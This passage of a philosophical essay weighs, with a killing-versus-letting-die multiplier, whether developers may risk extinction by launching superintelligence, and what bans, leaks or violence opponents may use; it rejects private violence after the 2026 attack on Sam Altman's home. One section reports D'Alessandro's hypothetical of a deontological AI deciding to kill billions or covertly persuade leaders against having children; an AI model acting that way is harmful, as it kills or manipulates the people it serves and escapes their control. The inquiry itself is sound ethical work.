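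Even in Bostrom's own model, waiting longer reduces life expectancy fairly little. A commenter who reproduced the model asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same case, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years.

A constraint with *m* at 10 makes the wait much longer. At the same rate of safety progress, developers would have to wait about 31 years, during which roughly two billion people now alive would die. Someone who has just lost a parent might reasonably ask what moral principle could justify those deaths. A threshold deontologist could answer that the surgeon in the transplant case also lets five people die whom he could save, but that answer is much harder to accept when the number is two billion.

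The required wait depends on whether waiting reduces the risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Less careful developers might carry on, research might move into secret military projects, or computing power might build up and make progress more sudden when the pause ended. If launching now is no riskier than launching later, haste passes this test for any value of *m*. The developer would still have to pass the earlier test, because a launch that is no more dangerous today than next year could still be far too dangerous.

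### What people want from longer lives

Häggström doubts that ordinary people want this gamble, and he objects that Bostrom mostly counts well-being and leaves out preferences. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a kind of deniability, since Bostrom can answer any complaint about reckless conclusions by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies.

The researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar objection in response to Bostrom's paper, arguing that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit thinks Bostrom's analysis treats the heart patient's operation as if a social planner would decide on it.

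Bostrom replies to each point. He argues that concern for children is offset by concern for parents, and that the wish that the world should not end belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not yet written. AI could explain the world to people, he says, most of whom already don't understand the devices they use. On the operation, he replies that an adviser can set out what is at stake without claiming the right to decide.

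The last reply is fair, but it makes the model less relevant to the threshold test. A developer who goes ahead without asking isn't giving advice, and benefits that people don't want are a poor basis for overriding their rights. The reply about the end of the world is weaker. Many people alive today would hate to see humanity end, so even a person-affecting view should include that preference.

#### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

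Another critic starts from Bostrom's footnote that *p* could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In the simple model, an AI that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years is as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of letting everyone live that long. The critic thinks most people would find the first deal horrifying. The second is even worse if we care at all about humanity's survival, because it would probably leave nobody alive, so we should reject both.

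Bostrom answers that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at risks of up to 97%, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. It ignores other important factors, including how the benefits are distributed. He adds that killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from letting technological progress continue, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery that gives everyone equal chances also produces very unequal outcomes, which many egalitarians dislike.

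The critic replies that the objection also applies to the more complicated models, though at a lower level of risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the model that maximizes life expectancy is when the risk is still 32%. This is equivalent to killing 32% of humanity so that the rest can live for a very long time.

A deontologist would welcome Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting progress continue, but it doesn't help the developers. A government that declines to ban AI might be letting progress continue, but if the system kills people, the company that launched it has done something much closer to killing.

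The multiplier easily rules out the 97% case. The deal fails once *m* is above about 1.05, so almost any constraint against killing forbids it. The 32% case is much more troubling. If we count years and set *m* at 50, the limit is 40%, so a developer would be allowed to launch a system that was certain to kill about 2.7 billion people. The filter on small gains doesn't exclude this case, because 1,360 years is an enormous gain for each survivor.

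Anyone who finds this result unacceptable has to choose a much larger *m* or stop counting all those years equally. If we count deaths, setting *m* at 50 would allow the system to kill at most 2% of people. That is still about 160 million, but it follows from applying Nagel's ratio to the whole world. Some may take this as a reason to reject such a low ratio, or to reject ratios altogether when the numbers are so large.

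A further objection is that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. Suppose a medieval alchemist had an elixir with a 4% chance of making everyone live for 1,400 years and a 96% chance of killing them all. On Bostrom's simple model, releasing it would have raised life expectancy, yet we would probably never have been born. No alchemist had anything like a 4% chance, but the example shows how heavily the model's result depends on the 1,400-year figure, since a large enough prize can make almost any gamble look attractive.

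### When the gain is wealth

Economists have asked a similar question about the goods and services people consume. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. In one of his examples, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. After forty years, people would be about fifty times richer, and the total risk would be about one in three. The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short summary of his work, reports that people in his models might accept this trade.

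That is a surprisingly high risk to take for money, and its size depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In a lecture for Markus' Academy (2023), Jones used logarithmic utility in the first of his two models, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich a person already is. Well-being then has no upper limit, so enough growth can justify a very large risk.

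Growiec and Prettner vary this assumption with a number, *θ*, that measures how sharply utility curves. At *θ* = 1, utility is logarithmic. When *θ* is above 1, the well-being that consumption can provide has a limit. At *θ* = 2, someone who consumes twenty times the minimum needed to survive has 95% of the well-being that unlimited wealth could give her.

A simple calculation with their formula, though not with their estimates, shows how much this matters. Suppose that everyone consumes twenty times the survival minimum and that AI would make everyone fifty times richer. The highest permissible risk of killing everyone is:

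| *θ* | With *m* at 1 | With *m* at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.1% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of how people behave support them. They find that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might choose not to develop the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. If utility has no upper limit, the planner might develop it anyway, but would still pay a lot for safety.

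They are cautious about relying on this, because the studies concern choices such as how much to save, and people's attitudes to saving may not tell us anything about their attitudes to extinction. They also point out that a few political leaders and company heads, who may be much more willing to gamble than the rest of us, will probably make the decision. A developer who uses a low *θ* because it matches his own taste for risk would be imposing that taste on everyone.

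Extra years of good health lose their value more slowly than extra wealth does. According to Bostrom, Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. With *θ* at 2, unlimited wealth could improve a comfortable life by only about 5%, whereas living 35 times as long might be worth many times as much. Growth could still save lives in poor countries, and those gains would pass the filter on small benefits. But a developer trying to justify a risk of several per cent will have to rely mainly on the lives that AI might save, and therefore on medical advances that nobody has yet made.

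## Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves

Calculations that count only existing people treat human extinction as about eight billion deaths. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen explains why many people think this leaves something out. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference seems to be that other people will outlive them. If that difference matters, a developer of superintelligence has to justify risking the end of humanity as well as the deaths.

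### The last one per cent

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so most of human history could still lie ahead if the survivors of the first war rebuilt.

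Counting deaths can't support Parfit's judgement. A war that kills 99% of people kills about 7.9 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills only 80 million more. By that count, going from 99% to 100% would be no worse than going from peace to a war that kills 1%.

Parfit described two groups who would agree with him. Utilitarians would regret losing the happiness of everyone who might have lived. The second group cares little about the sum of happiness but would regret losing the science, art and moral progress still to come.

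Only the utilitarian loss is easy to put into numbers. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today are counted.

We can add this loss to the threshold test. Let *F* be how many times worse it is to lose the future than to lose everyone now alive. Failing to create people isn't killing them, so the multiplier *m* should apply to the eight billion deaths but not to *F*. Suppose that a successful launch saves everyone now alive, and that humanity would otherwise have a safe future. Then the launch is permissible only if:

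1 − *p* ≥ *p* × (*m* + *F*), or *p* ≤ 1 / (1 + *m* + *F*)

| *F* | Highest risk with *m* at 1 | With *m* at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 33% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 1.25 million (Bostrom's estimate) | One in 1.25 million | One in 1.25 million |

In the last row, the constraint against killing no longer makes a difference, and a consequentialist opposes the gamble as firmly as a deontologist. Doubting the estimate does little to help the developer's case, because someone who gives it a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise sets *F* at zero, still can't accept a risk above about one in 12,500. The result therefore depends much more on whether people who may never exist count at all than on how many of them there might be.

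Häggström thinks there are good reasons to count future people, but he has come to see the argument as an impractical detour. In his view, it invites a dispute about people a million years from now, even though AI might kill us and our families by 2030.

### Projects, traditions and humanity itself

Extinction might be worse than the deaths it involves even if people who would never be born don't count morally. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks each reader to imagine living a normal life but knowing that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after the reader's own death, killing everyone then alive. He then sets those early deaths aside by borrowing a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile and humanity slowly dies out. Scheffler expects people would still lose heart, and activities such as cancer research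 or political reform would come to seem pointless. He concludes that much of what we do now has value for us only because we expect other people to come after us.

This loss falls on people who already exist, so even a person-affecting view can include it. It fits AI less well, because if a superintelligence killed everyone at once, nobody would live to see their work become pointless. Still, a cancer researcher does seem to lose something when her life's work comes to nothing, even if she never finds out. But it is hard to believe this loss is many times worse for her than being killed, so it supports a value of *F* below 1 rather than in the millions. A successful launch could also make her work pointless, if an AI cured cancer before she did.

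The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks our main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of particular people in its last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects these to reverse eventually and favour ending the species sooner. His view would give people alive today a strong reason to resist extinction, but it wouldn't justify treating 10¹⁶ future lives as an overwhelming reason to do so.

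Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake. Someone who values tigers in this way wants the species to survive but doesn't need there to be a trillion tigers. Frick's view can therefore explain why killing the last 1% of people would be much worse than killing an earlier 1%, without implying that we should create as many people as possible.

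It is less clear how to weigh final value against lives. Most people think it would be terrible for tigers to die out, but few would let a thousand children die to prevent it. Humanity may be worth far more than tigers, but its having final value doesn't determine how many lives we should sacrifice to preserve it.

It is also unclear what exactly has the value. *‘Humanity’* discusses a case of Frick's in which each generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of those before it. Frick says the species survives but "a lot of what we mean by ‘humanity’ is lost". If so, a superintelligence could destroy part of this value without killing anyone, for instance by taking over science and government so completely that people forgot how to do research or govern themselves. An opponent of AI who relies on Frick could count that loss as a harm whether the gamble on AI succeeds or fails.

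### Whether anyone would have a complaint

In 2017, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered what contractualists should say about extinction. People who never exist can't reject a principle, so on Scanlon's theory nobody is wronged by not being created. The end of art and science isn't a loss to them either. She concluded that extinction can be wrong only because of its effects on people who do exist, such as an early or painful death, or the distress of knowing that the end is coming. If everyone freely chose not to have children, she saw no obvious moral objection.

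In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) calls such positions "equivalence views", on which extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about. Parfit's is a "further-loss view". Equivalence views keep *F* at zero, but they are not permissive about AI, since a system that killed everyone would still give eight billion people the most serious complaint there is.

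Finneron-Burns's argument is convincing about who is wronged, but less so about what is bad. Scanlon's theory covers what people owe to one another, and he didn't think this was the whole of morality. If a man with no heirs burns the last copy of a great symphony that he owns, he may wrong nobody, but we can still think he has done something terrible. However, anyone who leaves possible people out when counting the benefits of AI should also leave them out when counting the losses, and anyone who sets *F* in the millions should count any further generations that AI would make possible as a benefit.

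### When deontological principles favour extinction

Some deontological principles imply that the absence of future people would be an improvement. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) asks what might happen if engineers gave such principles to a powerful AI, but most of his reasoning also applies to people. He starts from the idea that our reasons against harming are much stronger than our reasons for benefiting. Parents help to cause both the pains and the pleasures in their child's life. If harms need much larger benefits to justify them, then having a child is permissible only if the pleasures far outweigh the pains, and in a typical life they may not. David Benatar argued in 2006 that having children is wrong, but he relied on the claim that most lives are very bad, whereas D'Alessandro's argument works even if most lives are fairly good.

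If *m* is 50, for example, a life with ten times as much good as bad counts as a net harm, because the bad weighs five times as much as the good. Applying the same reasoning to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ possible people makes *F* an enormous negative number. A successful launch that led to a long future would then count as worse than one that killed everyone.

D'Alessandro finds similar problems in other deontological views. A contractualist who forbids imposing serious harms without consent has to explain why parents may have children, who can't consent to the harms that any life contains. Followers of Taurek, who deny that numbers matter, don't favour extinction but may not worry about it enough. If they must choose between preventing extinction and preventing the deaths of half of humanity, and they decide by a lottery weighted by the number of lives at stake, extinction has a one-in-three chance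 of happening.

These arguments support dying out by having no children much better than they support killing anyone. Most deontologists think each agent should avoid doing wrong, not prevent wrongdoing by whatever means work best. But D'Alessandro points out that some believe you may do a lesser wrong now to stop yourself from doing a greater one later. An AI with this belief might expect people to use it to create 10²³ digital minds or space colonists, and could decide to kill ten billion people painlessly first to avoid doing so. It could also avoid violence and persuade a few powerful leaders that nobody should have children.

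He doesn't claim that deontologists are committed to any of this. He expects most people to treat such a conclusion as evidence against the principle that led to it, and he worries that an AI wouldn't. As one possible fix, he considers lowering the multiplier to about two, though he notes that this brings the view close to consequentialism. It would also remove most of existing people's protection against a gamble with their lives.

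Restricting when the multiplier applies seems better than lowering it. D'Alessandro endorses a proposal of this sort that the philosopher Charlotte Unruh made in reply to the paralysis argument. On her view, doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't raise anyone's prior risk of suffering harm. A trip to the shops changes who will be born and what they will suffer, but it needn't raise anyone's prior risk. Releasing a dangerous AI raises everyone's risk of being killed, so the full multiplier still applies.

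Even if an impartial morality favoured extinction, we might be entitled to resist. D'Alessandro discusses Bernard Williams's example of benevolent, fair-minded aliens who understand us well and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams thought it would be right to fight them, out of something like loyalty to humanity. That loyalty also gives people a reason to oppose the AI gamble, even if they expect no moral loss from our absence.

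### Benefits that may not count at all

Many people who oppose the gamble would say that no benefit could outweigh a risk of extinction. A threshold deontologist can defend this without treating extinction as infinitely bad. Thresholds exist to let us avert catastrophes, as in the case of the hidden nuclear device, and it would be perverse to use the same permission to risk the greatest catastrophe in order to improve life. On this argument, no amount of extra wealth could reach the threshold, because people who are already comfortable don't avert a catastrophe by becoming richer. The same goes for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, for which Aaronson said he might accept a 2% risk.

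This argument is better than ranking extinction above every other loss. An absolute ranking would forbid any act with the slightest chance of causing extinction, a problem Huemer finds with all such priorities. It would also make a launch that was certain to kill half of humanity obligatory if the launch lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion.

The argument from the purpose of thresholds needs an exception for very small risks. A concert hall provides only enjoyment, and meetings held there have some minute chance of leading to a world war, yet building one is permissible. So the claim should be that no mere improvement can justify a *serious* risk of extinction. The cut-off for a serious risk will be somewhat arbitrary, and D'Alessandro notes that a cut-off provides no way to choose between forbidden acts when every option exceeds it, although an agent should choose a thousand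 deaths over extinction. But here the cut-off only has to fall between the risk from a concert hall and the risk from superintelligence, and most published estimates put the risk from AI far above the risk from a concert hall.

#### Ordinary death as a catastrophe

Bostrom would deny that AI offers only improvements. Almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century. If eight billion deaths in a day would be a catastrophe, it is hard to see why the same number spread over decades would not be. If they are, a cure for ageing would avert a catastrophe, and developers may appeal to a threshold after all.

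Parfit would answer that ordinary deaths leave humanity intact. Finneron-Burns can't give this answer, because on her view the survival of humanity matters only through its effects on existing people. She would have to say instead that the developer kills people, whereas people who die of ageing aren't killed by anyone, a distinction *m* already measures.

Bostrom's reply shows that preventing ordinary deaths is the right kind of benefit, but not that the benefit is large enough. With *m* at 50 and *F* at zero, the limit is still 2% if we count deaths, and any value for the future lowers it. His 97% result already includes the full benefit of curing ageing, and it is that high because it leaves out both *m* and *F*.

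#### Extinction on both sides

A more serious reply is that superintelligence might prevent extinction from other causes. Bostrom suggests that it could warn leaders about the consequences of their decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. He expects other technologies to become more dangerous without it. He also describes a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that we live in a "time of perils", when we can build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protecting ourselves. On this view, faster growth could improve our long-term chances even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

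Aaronson reasons similarly. Before considering AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change, ecological collapse and other dangers. He also warns that refusing a technology can be dangerous. Campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s thought they were saving the world by opposing nuclear power, he argues, but they increased our dependence on fossil fuels and so helped to cause climate change. The warning is fair, but a reactor accident could not have killed everyone, so humanity could have survived the mistake of building too many reactors.

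If superintelligence would prevent extinction, the argument from the purpose of thresholds no longer forbids launching it, because thresholds are meant to allow acts that avert disasters of this kind. Whether the launch is permissible then depends on how much risk it removes and how much it adds. On the Metaculus forecasts, AI accounts for about three of the five percentage points of risk this century, which leaves two for everything else. Suppose a launch would remove those two points completely, leaving aside its other benefits. If extinction is bad mainly because of the eight billion deaths, and *m* is 50, the launch may carry a risk of at most 0.04%. If extinction is bad mainly because of the lost future, and destroying a future is no worse than failing to save one, the limit is nearly 2%.

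Caring more about future generations therefore strengthens the developer's case here, although it weakened that case when humanity was otherwise safe. Even so, 2% is less than the share of the risk that the forecasters attribute to AI. Bostrom could reply that 2100 is an arbitrary cutoff.

It also matters whether the other dangers would kill everyone. Aaronson imagines survivors "huddled around the fire" arguing about how far AI was to blame for the end of civilization, so not everything he calls an existential catastrophe is extinction. If Parfit is right, it is a bad exchange to prevent a nuclear war that would kill 99% of people by accepting an equal risk of an AI that would kill everyone. If we count only deaths, the two risks are almost equally bad, and the cures for disease could be enough to justify the developer's gamble.

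Some of the other dangers may also come from AI. Bostrom fears that systems slightly short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons or provoke a major war. A company that helped build those systems would be responsible for its part in the danger.

### When waiting is possible

If the only choice is to launch now or never, both sides depend on controversial premises. An opponent who says that no benefit is enough has to believe that ordinary death isn't the kind of catastrophe that can meet the threshold, and that superintelligence wouldn't greatly reduce the risk of extinction from other causes. A defender can deny either premise, but then needs the gain to be large enough to satisfy *m*, and *F* to be small unless humanity is in grave danger even without superintelligence.

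Most of this matters less if the launch can be delayed, because a later launch could still cure ageing and guard against other dangers. The main benefit of launching a year early is then saving the 62 million people who would otherwise die during that year. With *m* at 50 and *F* at 100, launching a year early is permissible only if it adds at most 0.005 percentage points to the risk of extinction, a third of the limit when *F* is zero.

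Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would ignore even those deaths, and wait as long as safety research reduced the risk by more than other dangers increased it. Suppose that the risk from a launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% of itself each year, and that a successful launch would end all other risks of extinction. The best waits are then roughly:

| Yearly risk of extinction from other causes | With *m* at 1 | With *m* at 50 |
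|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51 years | 88 years |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 66 years |
| 1% | 8 years | 45 years |

The right-hand column is for someone who thinks that killing a person is fifty times worse than failing to save one, and that the same ratio applies to destroying humanity and failing to save it. For the same rate of safety progress, the best delay in Bostrom's simplest timing model is eight months. The contrast is consistent with his 2003 point that very long delays could be best from an impersonal point of view if they made extinction less likely. His recent paper leaves that point of view for later work.

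Most of the people alive today would be dead after 66 years. A threshold deontologist who puts any weight on their lives should choose a shorter wait, and how much shorter depends on *F*. But except when other dangers are very high and *m* is 1, these waits are decades long, so the deontologist could compromise and still wait much longer than eight months.

Bostrom worries that a long pause might never end, because each new generation in charge could find its own reasons for waiting. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. On an impersonal view, a permanent ban might leave humanity exposed to other dangers forever. The waits in the table do end, because research eventually makes launching less dangerous than waiting longer. They would also be much shorter if rivals kept building during the pause or if safety research stalled. A developer who wants to launch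 now therefore has to show that waiting wouldn't make the launch much safer, not just that the benefits are large.

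## Whether preventing extinction permits breaking other constraints

A company might launch superintelligence without showing any such thing, and other people would then have to decide what they may do to stop it. Restricting research limits people's liberty, leaking a company's documents breaks a promise, and sabotage destroys property. If high enough stakes can override the constraint against killing, the danger of extinction might easily override the constraints against these acts. Some AI companies appeal to the same danger in their own defence, arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise reach superintelligence first.

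### What high stakes require

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future should settle many of our most important decisions. A deontologist might agree that an option is best for the future and still deny that we ought to choose it. To close this gap, they offer a "stakes-sensitivity argument":

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious constraint applies and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor, we ought to choose one of the best options.
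2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, we ought to choose one of the best options.

The first premise resembles the threshold view but claims less. Greaves and MacAskill support it by noting that most people reject Kant's notorious claim that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, because it ignores how much is at stake. They also point out that in wartime people may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* calls the premise "extremely modest", since under moderate deontology, another name for the threshold view, high enough stakes already override serious constraints.

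The argument permits much less than a threshold for killing would. It might give a philanthropist reason to fund research on AI safety, or a graduate reason to choose a career in it. It doesn't apply to someone who would have to kill, because killing would violate a serious constraint.

### Torres's objection

Torres doubts that people will stop at donations and careers. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs, Torres writes that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", arguing that people who think a vast future is at stake may be willing to use "extraordinary means" against anyone in their way. Torres cites Greaves and MacAskill's calculation that, if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving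 a million lives.

Greaves and MacAskill weren't discussing killing, but we can put their figure into the multiplier rule. With *m* at 50, killing one innocent person would be permissible if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in two trillion. Even if we count only the eight billion people alive today, a reduction of one in 160 million would be enough. Torres's objection therefore applies to any threshold view with a low multiplier, not just to longtermism.

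Greaves and MacAskill reply in a footnote about whether the French Revolution's good effects could have justified the guillotine. They first say that near-absolutism is plausible for such serious constraints. This would work only if *m* were enormous. For a constraint to forbid killing one person unless doing so lowered the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, *m* would have to be 80 million if we count only existing people, and a trillion if we count 10¹⁴ future ones. They also say that there is almost always a less brutal way to achieve the same good, and that France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. This is probably true, but the revolutionaries would have said that they had no less brutal way.

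Limited aggregation offers a better defence. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 160 million gives someone with forty years left about eight more seconds of expected life. Suppose we judge gains by people's prospects and ignore any below four months, which Voorhoeve thinks is the smallest gain that can be weighed against a young person's life. An act would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points before its benefits counted towards justifying a killing.

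Greaves and MacAskill object that ignoring small gains would also rule out duties that people may have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could hardly affect any one person's prospects, but may still have had a duty to fight. That case seems different from killing a bystander, though, because the soldier was deciding what he himself would risk. We can add up tiny gains when asking what sacrifices people should make without doing so when asking whether someone may kill a bystander. *Staking Our Future*, by Mogensen, examines another objection, that future people would not exist if we acted differently. Greaves and MacAskill similarly reply that this objection would undermine the duty to fight climate change, since climate policy also changes who is born.

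Other replies defend longtermists rather than their arguments. The futurist Anders Sandberg said in Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia* that he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence, and that religion and the search for justice have also led to atrocities, yet we haven't given them up. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* concedes many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer versions of longtermism avoid them. Both replies are fair to the people concerned, but neither identifies which part of the calculation a threshold deontologist should reject.

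### When long-run effects seem to forbid everything

Long-run effects can also make constraints much more restrictive. Under Mogensen and MacAskill's paralysis argument, constraints seem to forbid even a trip to the shops. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (2020), MacAskill gives the example of a drive to the cinema. The drive slightly changes the traffic, which affects which children people conceive, and some of those children later cause fatal crashes.

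Suppose your trip eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000. For a consequentialist, these cancel out. With *m* at 50, the deaths you cause weigh as much as 50,000 that you fail to prevent, so the trip is permissible only if you can expect it to save another 49,000 lives. A trip to see a film won't meet that condition, but one that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 160,000 would. This helps explain the appeal of the response that Mogensen and MacAskill find most promising, a demanding duty to benefit the long-term future.

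The same effects would be a problem for the stakes-sensitivity argument. Even a donation to charity changes who is born and who dies, so if causing these remote harms infringed a serious constraint, almost every decision would infringe one. Deontologists who want to keep the argument have to show that the harms don't count, or that the donation does enough good to outweigh them.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that the remote harms that follow from our actions count against them. We might blame an arms trader for a murder, but not everyone in the supply chains that made it possible. A woman's marriage helped to cause her son's birth, but her schoolteacher did not, even if the son would never have existed without the teacher. This seems right, although it is hard to say where causation ends. Harms that people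 can foresee still count, so those who want to stop AI have to answer for deaths from diseases that it might have cured.

### Conditions on overriding a constraint

The law of self-defence and the theory of just war both require more than high stakes before one person may harm another. Similar conditions make sense for a threshold:

- the disaster is likely unless somebody acts;
- the act has a good chance of preventing it;
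- no milder means would work about as well;
- the good it can be expected to do is large enough to justify the harm.

Let *q* be the amount by which an act lowers the probability of extinction, compared with the best milder alternative. If we count only people alive today, the act is permissible only if *q* × 8 billion ≥ *m* × *h*. If *m* is 50, lowering the risk by one percentage point could in principle justify 1.6 million deaths. Proportionality therefore rules out very little when everyone's life is at stake, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

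Almost everything depends on *q*. It is close to zero if other developers would continue anyway or if a milder act would do as much good, and it is negative if the act makes an effective law less likely. Someone frightened by the prospect of eight billion deaths can easily overlook this, because doing nothing feels worse than doing anything.

### Bans, surveillance and leaks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, and they want governments to ban it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes how a ban might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training any AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which is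 less than some existing models used. Anyone with more than sixteen advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also forbid some research.

These measures restrict property and liberty, so it should take far less good to justify them than to justify a killing. Scher and colleagues admit that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, and that their ban would forgo useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule. They reject licensing as a milder alternative because regulators don't know how to make superintelligence safe either. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% risk could reasonably want to try licensing first.

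The ban would also have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A national ban would therefore impose most of the burdens of a worldwide ban but add little safety, unless it helped bring about an international one.

More people might also die under a ban because cures would be delayed. A deontologist could say that the government merely fails to prevent those deaths, but holding back a swimmer who is trying to rescue a drowning child seems worse than failing to help. If a ban is like holding back the swimmer, the multiplier counts against it. But a ban may be more like a police officer stopping an ambulance from speeding through a crowd. The patient may die as a result, but he had no right to be saved at such a risk to other people.

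#### Enforcing a ban

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) accepts that a ban ultimately depends on force, but argues that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. For example, people can avoid having an illegal datacentre seized by not building one. If a country defied the ban and diplomacy failed, he would have the coalition destroy its datacentre with conventional weapons, even if the country had nuclear ones.

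Torres cites this proposal as an example of how the fear of extinction can justify extreme measures. Suppose a strike has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills five billion people. If we hold the attackers responsible for those deaths and *m* is 50, the strike must lower the risk of extinction by at least 31 percentage points. If we blame only the country that retaliates, and so don't multiply the deaths, about 0.6 points would be enough. The strike could pass both tests if, as Yudkowsky believes, the datacentre would almost certainly produce something that killed everyone. It would fail the first test on Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25%.

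#### Watching people or watching chips

Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis supports much broader surveillance. He suggested that some future technology might make it so easy to devastate civilization that only far stronger policing and global governance could prevent such devastation. He described, but did not simply recommend, a scenario in which everyone wears a device that continuously records what they do.

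For now, inspectors can use a milder safeguard than monitoring people: they can monitor chips, because training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialized ones. Yudkowsky notes that countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without subjecting everyone on Earth to daily inspections. But chip monitoring would no longer work if better algorithms let people build dangerous systems on a few ordinary computers. Governments that put off a modest restriction now could later have to choose between a very intrusive restriction and no restriction.

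#### Employees who speak out

Employees can often warn the public without breaking a confidence. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, report that a researcher who had just quit Anthropic said people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed.

Suppose instead that an employee finds test results showing a serious danger that the company is hiding. A promise of confidentiality is a fairly light constraint, so giving the results to a regulator could be justified even if the chance of preventing a disaster were small. If the regulator did nothing, the employee might be justified in publishing them. Publishing the model would be very different, because it would give more people access to a dangerous system.

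### Private violence

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about AI causing human extinction, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set a date for his preliminary hearing by July.

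Some people online cheered the attack, but according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (2026), mainstream AI safety groups quickly distanced themselves from it. PauseAI, whose public forum the man had used, called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". The groups did this without playing down the danger. Altman himself wrote afterwards that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026).

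Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, but he rejects violence as a way to prevent it, mainly because it would not work. If one executive stopped, the company would appoint another. If one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips, and no single researcher has a secret that others won't find a few months later. He compares violence to killing puppies because your child has cancer, which wouldn't cure the cancer however sure you were of the diagnosis.

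He also thinks violence makes a ban less likely, because a movement that uses it loses the sympathy of politicians and the public. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was about 80% confident that violent ones don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do. Another commenter objected that successful movements tend to conceal their violence, and that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence in its favour. Both problems would make the effect harder to measure, but someone who wants to override a constraint against killing needs good evidence that *q* is positive, and doubts about the evidence against that aren't enough.

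Yudkowsky emphasizes effectiveness partly because a moral appeal would not convince everyone. But a deontologist shouldn't rest the whole case against killing on effectiveness. An attacker acts on a private forecast that nobody else has checked. Many people have sincerely believed that the world was about to end unless somebody acted, and so far they have all been wrong. If each of us were permitted to kill based on our own forecast, most of the killers would be mistaken, and everyone would have to live in fear of being killed because of someone else's forecast. Targets also couldn't keep themselves safe by obeying a known rule.

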